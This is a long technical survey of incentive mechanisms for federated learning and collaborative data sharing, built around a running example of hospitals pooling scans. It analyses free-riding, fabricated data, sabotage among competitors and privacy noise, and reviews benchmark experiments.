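Participants that spend more than the average of the others receive a subsidy, and those that spend less pay a tax. The payments add up to zero, so the scheme needs no outside money.

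For eight hospitals with equal costs, the right value of $\beta$ is 7/8. Under plain sharing, a hospital that sent nothing while the other seven spent $200,000 each would be about $172,000 better off than if it had contributed. With the tax, it would pay $175,000 for sending nothing, which would leave it slightly worse off than contributing.

With this $\beta$, the hospitals in effect split the total cost equally, no matter who collects the scans. Each hospital's utility is $a(M) - cM/8$, which is what a coordinated group would maximise. They therefore collect 2,500 scans together and gain 0.40 each. With $\beta$ set to 26/27, 27 hospitals paying $2,160 per scan would do equally well.

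The payments can also remove the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. If the other seven hospitals collected nothing, a single hospital could spend $1.6 million on 2,500 scans and receive $200,000 from each of the others. This works only if the hospitals have agreed in advance to pay even when they contribute nothing, and if the hospital that starts has enough patients. If no hospital has more than about 430 patients, none can produce a model worth even an eighth of its cost, so there is again an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

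Murhekar and colleagues prove a more general result for participants with different payoffs. If everyone contributes in equilibrium, welfare is as high as in any other arrangement where everyone contributes. Welfare can be, for example, the participants' average utility or the utility of the worst-off participant. The proof assumes that returns diminish from the first data point, so it does not cover accuracy curves that start flat.

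The result also does not guarantee that every participant does better than it would alone. In Meghrazi and colleagues' simulations of the scheme, 79% to 100% of participants were cumulatively worse off after 200 rounds than if they had worked alone. The comparison favors working alone, because it assumes that those participants have a fully trained model from the first round and ignores the resources needed to train it.

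One remedy is to limit contributions so that nobody's cumulative loss exceeds a set amount. Meghrazi and colleagues prove that if the limit is too tight, contributions very probably fall to zero. The shared model is poor at first, so everyone reaches the limit before the model has had time to improve. They propose announcing a grace period during which the limit does not apply.

### Pay what you contribute

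Procaccia and colleagues let a planner decide how much data each participant collects. The planner knows everyone's cost per data point but has to ask participants what mix of cases they see. A clinic might misdescribe its patients so that the planner gives more of the work to others. To prevent this, the planner pays each participant

$$p_i = c_i m_i + C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is a constant that does not depend on what participant $i$ reports.

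A participant cannot earn more by reporting falsely than by reporting honestly. Meeting its accuracy target is worth 1 to the participant, and the payment covers the cost of the data, so it ends up with $1 + C_i$ if the model meets the target and $C_i$ if it does not. If it reports honestly, the planner's assignment meets the target, so it receives the higher amount.

Finding the cheapest assignment is computationally hard, so the planner uses an approximation. With 1,000 candidate rules and a required confidence of 95%, the assignment it finds costs at most 3.3 times the minimum. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the best-known truthful scheme in economics, pays each participant according to how well the others do, so everyone has a reason to want the best outcome for the group, but it requires finding the exact optimum.

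Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no other payment rule works. Suppose a participant can change its report so that the planner asks it for one more data point, and everyone's target is met either way. If the payment rose by more than the point's cost, the participant would sometimes lie to be asked for it, and if the payment rose by less, it would sometimes lie to avoid it. The payment must therefore rise by exactly the cost. The proof covers two participants, an approximation loose enough to allow such changes, and payments that depend on a participant's report only through the contributions the planner assigns.

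The drawback is that the planner has to pay a lot. In the running example, it would pay the hospitals $1.6 million for 2,500 scans, and each hospital would also get a model worth $600,000 for free. The planner can recover some or all of this money by making $C_i$ negative, which turns it into a membership fee. A fee of $200,000 per hospital would cover the whole cost. Hospitals that cannot solve the problem alone should be willing to pay, since they would otherwise have no model. However, a hospital's fee cannot depend on its own report, so the fees may not add up to what the planner ends up paying.

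Procaccia and colleagues assume that every participant could reach its target alone, but the honesty proof requires only an assignment that meets everyone's target. The rule could therefore also work for problems that no participant can solve alone. The costs must be known, however, because a hospital that reported its own cost would gain by inflating it.

### Charging for the data that others supply

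*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* adapts the externality mechanism, a classical scheme for public goods, to participants whose data differ in relevance. Each participant proposes a contribution for everyone and a price for everyone's data. In equilibrium, the scheme reimburses each participant for its costs and charges it for all the data in the pool, including its own. The price per data point is what the last data point in the pool is worth to that participant, adjusted for relevance.

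For the eight hospitals at $640 per scan, the coordinated optimum is 2,500 scans, and the last scan adds 0.00008 to the value of each hospital's model. Each would therefore owe 2,500 × 0.00008 = 0.20 for data, which equals what it spent on its own scans, so no money would change hands. Each would gain 0.40. Payments matter when data or costs differ, because a hospital whose scans help many others then receives money from hospitals that benefit more than they contribute.

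*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* reports that this scheme maximises total welfare at every equilibrium and leaves nobody worse off than if they had learned alone, provided that no participant's data harm another's model. If a participant's data do more harm than good to the others, the charge gives that participant a reason to stay out.

However, these guarantees assume that returns to data diminish from the first data point. The participation guarantee also assumes that everyone would collect some data alone, so it does not cover problems that nobody would attempt alone.

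### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a standard method for dividing a joint gain. It gives each participant the average amount it adds to the gain, taken over all the orders in which participants could join the group. The shares add up to the total gain, and a participant that never adds anything gets nothing (*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, 2026).

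Suppose hospital A has 300 scans, B has 200 and C has 100. All three together can train a model worth about $184,000, and A and B alone can train one worth $106,000. A model trained on 400 scans or fewer is worthless, so no other pair, and no hospital alone, can train one of any value.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $0 | $106,000 | $78,000 |
| A, C, B | $0 | $184,000 | $0 |
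| B, A, C | $106,000 | $0 | $78,000 |
| B, C, A | $184,000 | $0 | $0 |
| C, A, B | $0 | $184,000 | $0 |
| C, B, A | $184,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | $79,000 | $79,000 | $26,000 |

A and B get equal shares although A has more scans, because no useful model is possible without both. Calculating the shares exactly requires knowing the model's value for every combination of participants. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 participants, which means about a million combinations.

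These shares divide the value of data that the hospitals already have. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that guarantees for such rewards usually assume that participants are willing to contribute their data. If hospitals know in advance that they will be paid by Shapley value, they will generally collect too much data, because the value is an average that includes small groups, where an extra scan is worth more than it is in the full federation.

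At $640 per scan, eight hospitals rewarded this way have an equilibrium in which each collects about 968 scans, or 7,700 in total, and gains 0.15. They collect three times as much data as under the coordinated plan, but each gains less than half as much.

When data differ, some participants may also do worse than they would alone. For example, a hospital whose scans help only itself gets credit for what the scans add after others have contributed, which is less than the scans would be worth to the hospital if it trained alone. The externality mechanism avoids this problem, but its rewards can differ widely from Shapley shares. In one numerical example in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, it gave one participant 139% of its Shapley share and another 80%.

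### How the rules compare

The table applies each rule to the eight hospitals at $640 per scan. It assumes that they are identical and have enough patients.

| Rule | Payments | Information needed | Total scans | Gain to each | Can contributing nothing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sharing | None | None | 625 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Accuracy shaping, most data | None | Costs and accuracy curve | 10,000 | 0 | Yes |
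| Accuracy shaping, steeper slope | None | Costs and accuracy curve | 2,500 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Taxes and subsidies | Between members | Costs, and payoffs if they differ | 2,500 | 0.40 | No, if payment is binding |
| Pay what you contribute | $1.6 million to members, less any fees | Costs and honest reports of case mix | 2,500 | 0.60 before fees | No, the planner assigns contributions |
| Externality mechanism | Between members | Members' proposals and prices | 2,500 | 0.40 | Not settled for curves that start flat |
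| Shapley payments | Between members | Model value for every combination | 7,700 | 0.15 | No, if payment is binding |

Maleki and colleagues propose a training procedure that needs neither payments nor weaker models. When there are several equilibria, it can guide participants to the one with the highest welfare. But it cannot create new equilibria, and under plain sharing no equilibrium has more than 625 scans.

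Accuracy shaping with a steeper slope looks like the best choice for a group that cannot use payments, because it can match the coordinated outcome. The group still has to get past the critical mass, for example with data from the platform. Binding payments can remove that obstacle if at least one hospital has enough patients to start alone. If every hospital has too few, as is likely with a rare disease, several have to commit at the same time even with binding payments.

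## Theory of false data, rivalry and privacy costs

Accuracy shaping and most payment rules need a server that counts contributions, and a hospital can inflate the count. In the running example, a hospital that copied old files or generated artificial scans could spend almost nothing to get a model that costs each honest hospital $800,000. In the models so far, hospitals also do not mind if others improve, and lost privacy simply adds to the cost of each scan. Dropping these assumptions mostly makes a federation harder to start, though not always for the hospitals that need it most.

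### Fabricated data

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, point out that if a server returns the others' data only to participants who submit enough of their own, a participant can submit invented data, receive the others' data and discard what it invented before doing its own analysis. The others do not know which data to discard. A simple plausibility check does not help much, because a cheat can collect a few real cases, fit a distribution to them and draw the rest from it.

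In their setting, $m$ participants want to estimate the average of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Each case costs $c$, and each participant wants to minimise its squared error plus its costs. Alone, it would minimise

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + cn,$$

which means collecting $n = \sigma/\sqrt{c}$ cases. Suppose 25 hospitals want to know the average recovery time for an operation, with $\sigma = 10$ days and $c = 0.01$. Alone, each would study 100 patients, for an error of 1 and a cost of 1. The best joint plan is 20 patients each, which brings the error and the cost down to 0.2 apiece. But a hospital that submits 20 invented recovery times and uses the other 480 has an error of 0.21 and no costs.

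Chen and colleagues have the server compare each submission with the others' data. For each hospital $i$, it draws 20 of the others' cases at random and returns them unchanged. It adds noise to the remaining 460, with variance

$$\eta_i^2 = \alpha^2\left(\bar{Y}_i - \bar{Z}_i\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{Y}_i$ is the average of the hospital's submission, $\bar{Z}_i$ is the average of the 20 unchanged cases, and $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on $m$, $c$ and $\sigma$. A hospital that studies five patients and makes up 15 more from them still has an average no more accurate than that of five patients. The expected squared gap is then at least 25 instead of 10, so the hospital receives data with at least 2.5 times as much added variance.

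Chen and colleagues prove that collecting 20 cases and reporting them honestly is a Nash equilibrium, and that no hospital does worse than it would alone. The combined error and cost is at most twice the minimum, or 0.8 per hospital in the example, compared with 2 for a hospital alone. It exceeds the minimum because two honest samples rarely agree exactly, so honest hospitals receive some noise too. If the law already deters fabrication, as it may for hospitals, the server can require 20 cases and achieve the minimum.

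Comparing averages works less well for other kinds of data. Someone who roughly knew the average could cheat by reporting 20 identical recovery times. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) reports that the earlier method does not generalise beyond normally distributed data, so it instead builds on a test that compares whole distributions. According to *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (2024), the price of stability can be on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ when costs are unequal, and no mechanism can avoid this in the worst case.

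Everyone in Chen and colleagues' model has a solo option, because the error without any data is unlimited and some data are therefore always worth collecting. The effects on data holders without a solo option have to be inferred. The added noise should raise the critical mass. If it made the others' scans half as informative, a hospital in the running example would need them to promise 625 scans instead of 312.5. The check would also penalize a rare-disease hospital with only five patients, because it would look just like the cheat who studied five and would receive equally noisy data.

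### Exaggerated updates

A participant can also distort the updates it sends without inventing any records. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the shared model predicted a stay of five days, although hospital B's patients stay only two. If B triples every change it sends, the prediction settles at four days. B's error falls from three days to two, and A's rises from one to two.

Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, show that differences in data alone are enough to create this incentive. Their participants care only about their own accuracy and don't want to harm anyone. If they all exaggerate, they can all end up with worse estimates.

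Their remedy is a payment in each training round. Participant $i$ sends an update $m_i$ and pays

$$C\left(\lVert m_i \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\lVert m_j \rVert^2\right),$$

where $C$ sets the size of the payments and $N$ is the number of participants. Tripling an update multiplies the first term by nine. The payments add up to zero, and Chakarov and colleagues prove that if the others are honest, a participant's best response is close to honesty. However, a participant with unusual data may send large updates honestly and have to pay for them. The limit they prove on each payment rises with the differences in the data and falls as more participants join.

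These papers do not analyse critical mass. A hospital that expects to lose something by joining would presumably want more partners first. A hospital that cannot train a useful model alone is probably the most tempted to exaggerate, since one with a decent model of its own can use that when the shared model fits badly.

### One hospital, several accounts

A participant can also increase its share by registering as several participants, without altering its data. In the earlier Shapley example, hospitals A, B and C had 300, 200 and 100 scans, and A's share of the $184,000 gain was about $79,000. If A registers as two hospitals with 150 scans each, its two shares add up to $90,000. B's share falls from $79,000 to $64,000, although the pool contains the same scans.

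Qi and Zhu (2024), in *Mechanism for Collaborative Federated Learning*, prove that Shapley payments encourage this kind of splitting and that it slows training, because the server has to coordinate more accounts. Their upper limit on communication grows with the 3/4 power of the number of data units under Shapley payments, and with the 3/4 power of the number of real participants under the alternative they prefer. For eight hospitals with 2,500 scans in total, having one account per scan instead of one per hospital would make that limit about 74 times as high.

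The alternative is to pay each participant its marginal contribution, which is what the group would lose if that participant left. Qi and Zhu find that this removes the incentive to split, but the payments no longer add up to the gain. In the example, they would total $445,000 for a model worth $184,000. Paying marginal contributions also seems not to prevent splitting near a minimum viable dataset. As one hospital, A has a marginal contribution of $184,000, because B and C gain nothing without it. If A splits in two, each half has a marginal contribution of $126,000, for a total of $253,000. Splitting pays here because A's scans are worth more together than separately, which cannot happen if returns diminish from the first scan.

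*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes dividing a dataset among accounts from submitting the same records under several names. Software can find copies and near-copies, but dividing a dataset without overlap creates none. Hospitals can check that a new member is a real hospital. Such checks are much harder on an open platform, and Qi and Zhu cite press reports of people running several accounts on data marketplaces. Splitting doesn't change the amount of data, so it should affect the critical mass only by making training more expensive.

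### When competitors share

The models above ignore what a better model does for a rival. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, consider firms that use data to lower their production costs, such as taxi companies that schedule drivers. A firm with $n$ data points has a cost per unit of

$$c(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}},$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfect model, $b$ is the most that data can save, and a lower $\beta$ means a harder learning task. The number $\gamma$ measures how similar the firms' products are, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. When two firms each choose how much to produce, firm 1's profit is

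$$\left(\frac{2 - \gamma - 2c_1 + \gamma c_2}{4 - \gamma^2}\right)^2.$$

Suppose a large taxi firm has records of 144,000 trips and a small one has 25,000. Let $\gamma = 0.8$, $a = 0.3$, $b = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, with $n$ in thousands of trips and profits in units of $100 million.

| | Large firm's cost | Small firm's cost | Large firm's profit | Small firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.400 | 0.540 | $6.1 million | $1.7 million |
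| Joint model | 0.392 | 0.392 | $4.7 million | $4.7 million |

The joint model is better than either firm's own, but the large firm loses almost a quarter of its profit. Its costs barely fall, while the small firm's fall a lot. The small firm then offers more rides, which pushes the large firm's price down from 0.648 to 0.609. With these datasets, the large firm would agree to share everything only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.1.

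Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that firms whose products do not compete always gain from sharing data. If their products compete, a firm gains only when its rival holds a large enough share of the combined data. The required share is larger when the products are more alike, when the firms compete on price instead of quantity, and when the task is easier. Harder tasks favour sharing because additional data stay useful for longer. In simulations with three or four firms, the firms also formed larger groups when tasks were harder and products were less similar.

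Two firms that would not share all their data can still agree to share part of it. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that when two firms bargain over how much to exchange, the smaller one shares everything, and the larger one withholds more the larger it is relative to the smaller. In the taxi example, the large firm would share data on about 2,500 trips in return for data on all 25,000 of the small firm's trips. Both would gain, but the small firm's profit would rise only to about $1.8 million.

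Another approach is to design the exchange so that competitors' relative positions don't change. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study firms that attract customers through the accuracy of their recommendations. The firm with the most data receives everyone else's, and the others receive just enough to improve in the same proportion. If two firms succeed with 50% and 30% of customers, and all the data together would allow 60%, the second firm gets enough to reach 36%. Both firms gain, and the ratio of their market shares stays the same.

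Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that no firm benefits from hiding data under this contract if returns to data always diminish. Using hotel bookings from Expedia, they estimate that profits would rise by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains for hard tasks and firms of similar size. The contract requires firms to exchange actual records through a trusted intermediary, so it does not directly apply to federated learning.

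Firms in both models can operate alone, but the formulas suggest what would happen if they could not. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, two firms with equal costs always gain from a joint model, however similar their products. Two rivals that both lack a working model should therefore be willing to share, since neither has a lead to protect. A firm that already has a working model would have good reason not to share with a rival that lacks one. The equal-gain contract would not help in that case, because it entitles a firm to an improvement in proportion to the value of its own model, so a firm whose model is worth nothing would be entitled to no gain.

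Rivalry can also raise the critical mass, even among equals. Suppose every hospital in the running example loses $10,000 in business for each of its seven rivals that gets a working model. Previously, if the others had promised 313 scans, a hospital would have broken even by topping up the total. Now topping up would also give all seven rivals a working model, which would lose the hospital $70,000. It therefore waits until the others have more than 400 scans, enough for a working model without its help. If the loss does not depend on how good the rivals' models are, it makes the federation harder to start but gives members no reason to leave later. This is an extrapolation from the earlier model, not a published result.

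### When competitors sabotage

A firm that joins can still send misleading updates. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) analyses participants who want an accurate estimate for themselves and inaccurate ones for their rivals. Each participant's reward is the average squared error of the others, minus $\lambda$ times its own. A saboteur adds random noise to its message and later subtracts that noise from the shared result, so only the others' estimates get worse. As long as the others give the shared result any weight, more noise always increases the saboteur's reward. No equilibrium therefore has a finite amount of distortion, and collaboration becomes useless.

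Payments can prevent this. If participants pay in proportion to the squared distance between their message and the average message, and the server redistributes the money, honesty is an equilibrium once the rate exceeds

$$\frac{1}{(N-1)^2 - 1}.$$

For eight participants the required rate is 1/48, which is low because one of many participants can do little damage to the average. Honest participants pay nothing on average, and when there are eight, each prefers joining to working alone if $\lambda$ is above about 0.16. Dorner and colleagues extend the payments to training over many rounds, where a high enough rate keeps the distortion as small as desired.

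They also propose a remedy that involves no payments, in which the server sends noisier results to participants whose messages look suspicious. When they used a language model to translate their proofs into the proof-checking language Lean, they discovered that the original theorem was wrong, because a participant can ignore the server's result, rely on its own data and sabotage the others without limit. The corrected theorem requires every participant to give the shared result at least some weight.

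Only participants that can produce a useful estimate alone can use this loophole. A hospital that cannot do so has to rely on the shared estimate, so the threat of a noisier result should work best against the participants that federated learning is supposed to help. Dorner and colleagues do not examine that case. They do not study critical mass either, but a hospital that expected sabotage would have to discount whatever the others promised.

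### How privacy noise shifts the threshold

Differential privacy limits how much an update can reveal about individual patients. A randomised procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $O$,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in O].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or changing one patient's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so the result reveals little about that patient. The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the most one record could move the result, divided by $\varepsilon$. If hospital stays range from 0 to 20 days, one patient can move the average of 100 patients by up to 0.2 days and the average of five by up to 4 days. A hospital with five patients therefore needs 20 times as much noise as one with 100 for the same protection.

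The noise can make a small participant a burden. Wu, Farokhi and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Collaboration in Convex Machine Learning with Differential Privacy*, prove that for a well-behaved class of models, the loss from noise is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \frac{1}{\varepsilon_i^2},$$

where $n$ is the total number of records. Take two hospitals with 1,000 records each and $\varepsilon = 1$. If a third joins with 50 records and insists on $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this limit becomes almost 50 times as high. In tests on loan and credit-card data, Wu and colleagues found that small datasets with strict privacy could indeed make the joint model worse, and they recommend leaving them out. For a rare disease, that could mean excluding most of the hospitals.

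Tsoy, Mihalkova and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Mutual Benefits from Federated Learning in Privacy-Sensitive Domains*, derive how many participants are needed before everyone gains. Each participant has data on the same average and dislikes both error and privacy loss. Let $r_i$ be the smallest amount of noise that participant $i$ would accept, expressed as a multiple of the variance of its own estimate. An arrangement that benefits everyone exists exactly when

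$$\sum_i \frac{1}{1 + r_i} > 1.$$

If nobody cares about privacy, every $r_i$ is zero and two participants are enough. If each insists on noise with nine times the variance of its own estimate, each term is 0.1 and 11 participants are needed. Privacy concerns therefore create a critical mass even where the accuracy curve has no flat start and everyone could learn alone. Tsoy and colleagues also show that the condition is always met with enough participants, provided that the weight each gives to accuracy does not shrink towards zero.

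Where the curve does start flat, the effect could be more drastic. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that privacy noise halves the information in every scan. In the running example, the minimum viable dataset then doubles to 800 scans, and a hospital in effect pays $1,280 for the information in one clean scan. That is just above the $1,250 limit beyond which plain sharing produces no data, however many hospitals join. A coordinated group could still succeed, but it would need four members instead of two.

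Letting participants choose how much noise to add creates another free-rider problem, because each gets all the benefit of its own privacy but bears only part of the loss in accuracy. Pejó, Tang and Biczók (2017), in *Together or Alone*, model two data holders who make this choice. Not collaborating is always an equilibrium. If one holder protects its data completely, the joint model is no better than what either could train alone, so the other has no reason to reveal anything. Pejó and colleagues define the "Price of Privacy" as the fraction of the possible accuracy gain that the holders lose by protecting their data.

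Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, find that when participants decide both whether to join and how much noise to add, they add so much that large groups either fail to form or produce poor estimates. If a coordinator instead sets one noise level for everyone and participants decide only whether to join, the results come within a constant factor of the best possible, so most of the harm comes from letting participants choose their own noise.

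Pejó and colleagues assume that both data holders can train a reasonable model alone, and Tsoy and colleagues also compare joining with learning alone. Bassily and colleagues mention rare diseases as a motivation but do not single out participants who cannot learn alone. A hospital in that position should accept a greater loss of privacy, because its alternative is no model at all. It may have little say, though, since protecting a handful of patients takes the most noise and the other members may prefer to do without its data.

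## Controlled experiments on benchmark datasets

The accuracy curves in the earlier sections are formulas, so researchers use experiments to measure how much pooling helps in practice. They usually divide a public dataset among simulated participants and compare local models, which each participant trains alone, with a federated model and a centralised one trained on all the data. *Federated Survival Analysis in Healthcare* (2026), which uses breast cancer data, is a typical example. Researchers test the models on cases that each participant kept out of training. The gap between the local and centralised scores shows how much pooling could add, and the gap between the federated and centralised scores shows how much performance is lost by leaving the data where they are.

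### Hospital readmissions

In *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, Manjah, Remacle and colleagues used this design to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They divided real patient records from MIMIC-IV among simulated hospitals, and did the same with artificial records from Synthea. Their software, which Manjah and Remacle describe in *fed-omop*, can split patients according to a parameter α, and a lower α makes the hospitals differ more. The hospitals share most layers of the personalised model in the table, but each trains the last ones itself.

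| | MIMIC-IV, α = 0.7 | MIMIC-IV, α = 2 | Synthea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, average hospital | 0.762 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Local, worst hospital | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.669 |
| Federated averaging, average hospital | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.696 |
| Federated averaging, worst hospital | 0.757 | 0.839 | 0.685 |
| Personalised, average hospital | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.680 |
| Personalised, worst hospital | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.673 |
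| Centralised | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The MIMIC-IV scores appear to be accuracy, the share of correct predictions. The Synthea scores appear to be AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who returned than to one who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

When the hospitals were fairly similar, federated averaging closed about 86% of the gap between local and centralised training. When they differed more, it closed less than half of the gap, and the worst hospital did slightly worse than the average hospital working alone. The personalised model helped that hospital a lot. On the artificial patients, federated averaging closed less than a quarter of the gap, and personalisation did not help the average hospital.

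Accuracy can mislead here because, if 76% of patients did not return, a model that never predicted a readmission would be as accurate as the average local model at α = 0.7. Manjah and colleagues also do not state how many hospitals they simulated, so we cannot tell from the scores how much data a hospital needs before its own model becomes useful.

Leaving data in place can reduce performance much less than it did in the Synthea test. In *Feasibility of Fully Data-Driven Federated Learning on Large Observational Health Data*, Fridgeirsson and Reps split Dutch health records among five simulated sites and predicted dementia, lung cancer and readmission. Federated and centralised models performed almost equally well on all three. The study used only logistic regression, a simple type of model. It did not train local models, so its results do not show whether the sites gained anything by training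 together.

### Small participants gain most

In *FedIncome*, Amed, Sen and Banerjee (2026) compared participants with very different amounts of data. They took almost 500,000 loans with verified incomes from LendingClub, a US lending platform, and treated each state as a separate lender that wanted to estimate its applicants' incomes. North Dakota had 743 loans and California had 68,743. They trained the models on loans made from 2015 to 2017 and ran the main test on loans from 2018.

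The best federated model explained 60.8% of the variation in income, and the centralised model explained 61.9%. The real gap is probably wider, because each state's data went through about 30 rounds of training on average in the federated version and only 10 in the centralised one. When Amed and colleagues trained the centralised model for longer, it explained 64.1%. The choice of federated method made more difference than centralising the data, since ordinary federated averaging explained 60.4% and one of the alternatives explained only 47.1%.

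Federated training beat local training for small, medium and large states, and the small ones gained most, as the theory of diminishing returns predicts. More surprisingly, the federated model also beat the centralised one in the 17 smallest states, by 3.8 percentage points on average, while the 17 largest did slightly better with the centralised model. One possible reason is that each state rescaled its own data in the federated version, whereas the centralised version used one scale for the whole country. Amed and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

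They estimate that the two shared models are equally good for a state with about 4,790 training loans. That number marks the point where one shared model overtakes the other, not the minimum amount of data a lender needs for its own data to be useful. Real lenders would also differ from one another in ways that these 50 do not, because these are all parts of one company and record income in the same way.

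### When pooling makes the model worse

*FedRSPO+* (2026) trains simulated participants to solve packing problems and measures how far their solutions fall short of the best possible ones. The centralised model fell short by 0.32% when everyone's cases came from the same source, but by about 7% when the sources differed. Participants that trained alone fell short by about 3% on average, and they beat the centralised model in every test where the sources differed.

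The result can also depend on whose data researchers test on. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026) compares models that recognise people's physical activities. Each participant's own model did better than the centralised model on that participant's data, but on everybody's data the local models got only 30% to 60% right, while the centralised model got 89%. A hospital may therefore have little use for partners if it only wants a model for its usual patients, but may need them if it expects new kinds of patient.

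### Gradual gains

None of these experiments shows a sudden change from a useless model to a useful one, but none was designed to detect one. A direct test would begin with participants that each have too little data and add them one at a time. *An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (2025) comes a little closer by comparing two participants with four. Each had 400 chest X-rays, half of them from Covid-19 patients. Accuracy was higher with four participants, but the model found a slightly smaller share of the true cases. Two group sizes are too few to distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one. Centralised training did better than the group of four, although both used 1,600 images.

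Procaccia and colleagues started with much smaller datasets. They chose the two writers with the most samples in FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. They trained a small neural network on 10 to 450 characters in total and repeated each test 100 times. Loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell as the number of characters grew, whatever the mix of the two writers. This fits the mostly smooth learning curves that Yan and colleagues found in tabular data, and doesn't support the idea that the curve starts flat.

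The experiments mainly tested whether it matters who supplies the data. They kept the total amount of data fixed and varied the first writer's share. The loss on the first writer's own test characters fell as that share grew. Procaccia and colleagues report the same pattern for a model that predicts the next letter in the lines of Hamlet and Iago. When they replaced the second participant with a random mixture of five others, the first participant still benefited more from its own data.

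Because the total was fixed, each character from the first writer replaced one from the second. The experiment therefore shows that a participant's own data are worth more to it than a partner's, but not that a partner's data are worthless. Procaccia and colleagues did not convert the difference into a relevance weight. In the earlier example of eight hospitals, contributions stopped altogether if another hospital's scan was worth less than a seventh of one's own, and this experiment cannot show whether the two writers' data are above or below that threshold. The researchers also trained directly on the mixed data instead of using federated averaging.

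### Cutting a contribution by three quarters

A smooth curve still produces a threshold if participants need a particular accuracy. Blum and colleagues gave four simulated participants a target accuracy of 70% on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters. Each participant had 1,600 letters for training and 400 for testing. Two had mostly letters that are hard to learn from, and two had mostly easy ones. Training began with a model that had already been trained to about 55% accuracy on 30,000 other letters, so the participants' data only had to raise accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

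When all four participants contributed all their data, federated averaging brought each of them to its target within ten rounds of training in all 100 runs. Blum and colleagues then had one randomly chosen participant use only a quarter of its letters. That participant still had a 94% chance of reaching its target within ten rounds.

They compared this with an algorithm that starts with equal shares and tests the model on each participant's data after every round. In the next round, participants below their target supply more data, and those that have reached it supply a smaller share. Under this algorithm, a participant that used only a quarter of its letters had a 45% chance of success.

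The two numbers give a rough idea of the temptation. If each letter costs $c$, the cut saves $1{,}200c$. Under federated averaging, it adds six percentage points to the risk of failure, so it pays as long as the model is worth less than

$$\frac{1{,}200c}{0.06} = 20{,}000c,$$

which is 12.5 times the cost of a full contribution. Under the other algorithm, the added risk is 55 points if full contributors always succeed there too. The cut then pays only if the model is worth less than about 1.4 times the cost of a full contribution. This calculation treats failure after ten rounds as final, although a participant might succeed later.

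All four participants could have reached 70% accuracy alone with all their letters, but the two with hard letters would have needed almost three times as long. When they trained alone on half their letters or fewer, their average accuracy stayed below 70%. A participant that contributes 400 letters therefore probably depends on the others for its success.

The experiment is relevant to participants that cannot learn alone, because one that owned only 400 letters would get exactly the same result as one that held back 1,200. The 94% is good news for the small participant, since it shows how much the other three can make up for. But the algorithm that discourages defectors would also cut the small participant's chances to 45%, because it responds only to the amount of data and cannot distinguish a participant that has little from one that withholds it.

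Blum and colleagues tested one defector at a time, so the 94% does not apply if all four cut back together. It is also an early result from a single dataset, although they report similar patterns with more participants and larger samples. The experiment measures what a defector would gain but cannot show whether a real hospital would defect, because a program reduced the contribution. A hospital might not know that it could safely contribute less, or might worry about its reputation with its partners.

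### Leaving early

A participant can also contribute fully at first and leave as soon as the shared model is good enough for its own purposes. Han, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning*, simulated this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, divided so that participants had very different data. Average accuracy peaked at about 46% before anyone left and fell to about 22% after several departures. The model got worse because the server kept training it with the remaining participants' data, which pulled it away from what it had learned from those who left.

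Saving earlier versions of the model would easily avoid part of this damage, but Han and colleagues assume that the server cannot do this. A server that saved the best version would still have 46%, though it would miss any improvement the departed participants' data could have brought.

Han and colleagues propose a training method that gives participants no reason to leave. In each round, the server predicts which participants are about to be satisfied and removes the part of the next update that would change the model's error for them, so the model improves only for the others. Training stops when everyone is close to satisfied. In a test with two participants, one left after about 130 rounds of federated averaging, and accuracy then dropped considerably. With the new method, both stayed and the model kept improving.

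The method resembles accuracy shaping because it withholds a good enough model until the participant has done its part. It relies on participants to report honestly how well the model serves them. A participant that exaggerated its error could presumably still get a satisfactory model early and leave.

### Simulated choices and payments

Maleki and colleagues let simulated participants choose how much data to use as training progressed. In one test with images of handwritten digits, five participants each had a limit of between 6,000 and 18,000 images. Three increased their contributions to the limit and two cut theirs to zero, for a total of 46,000 images.

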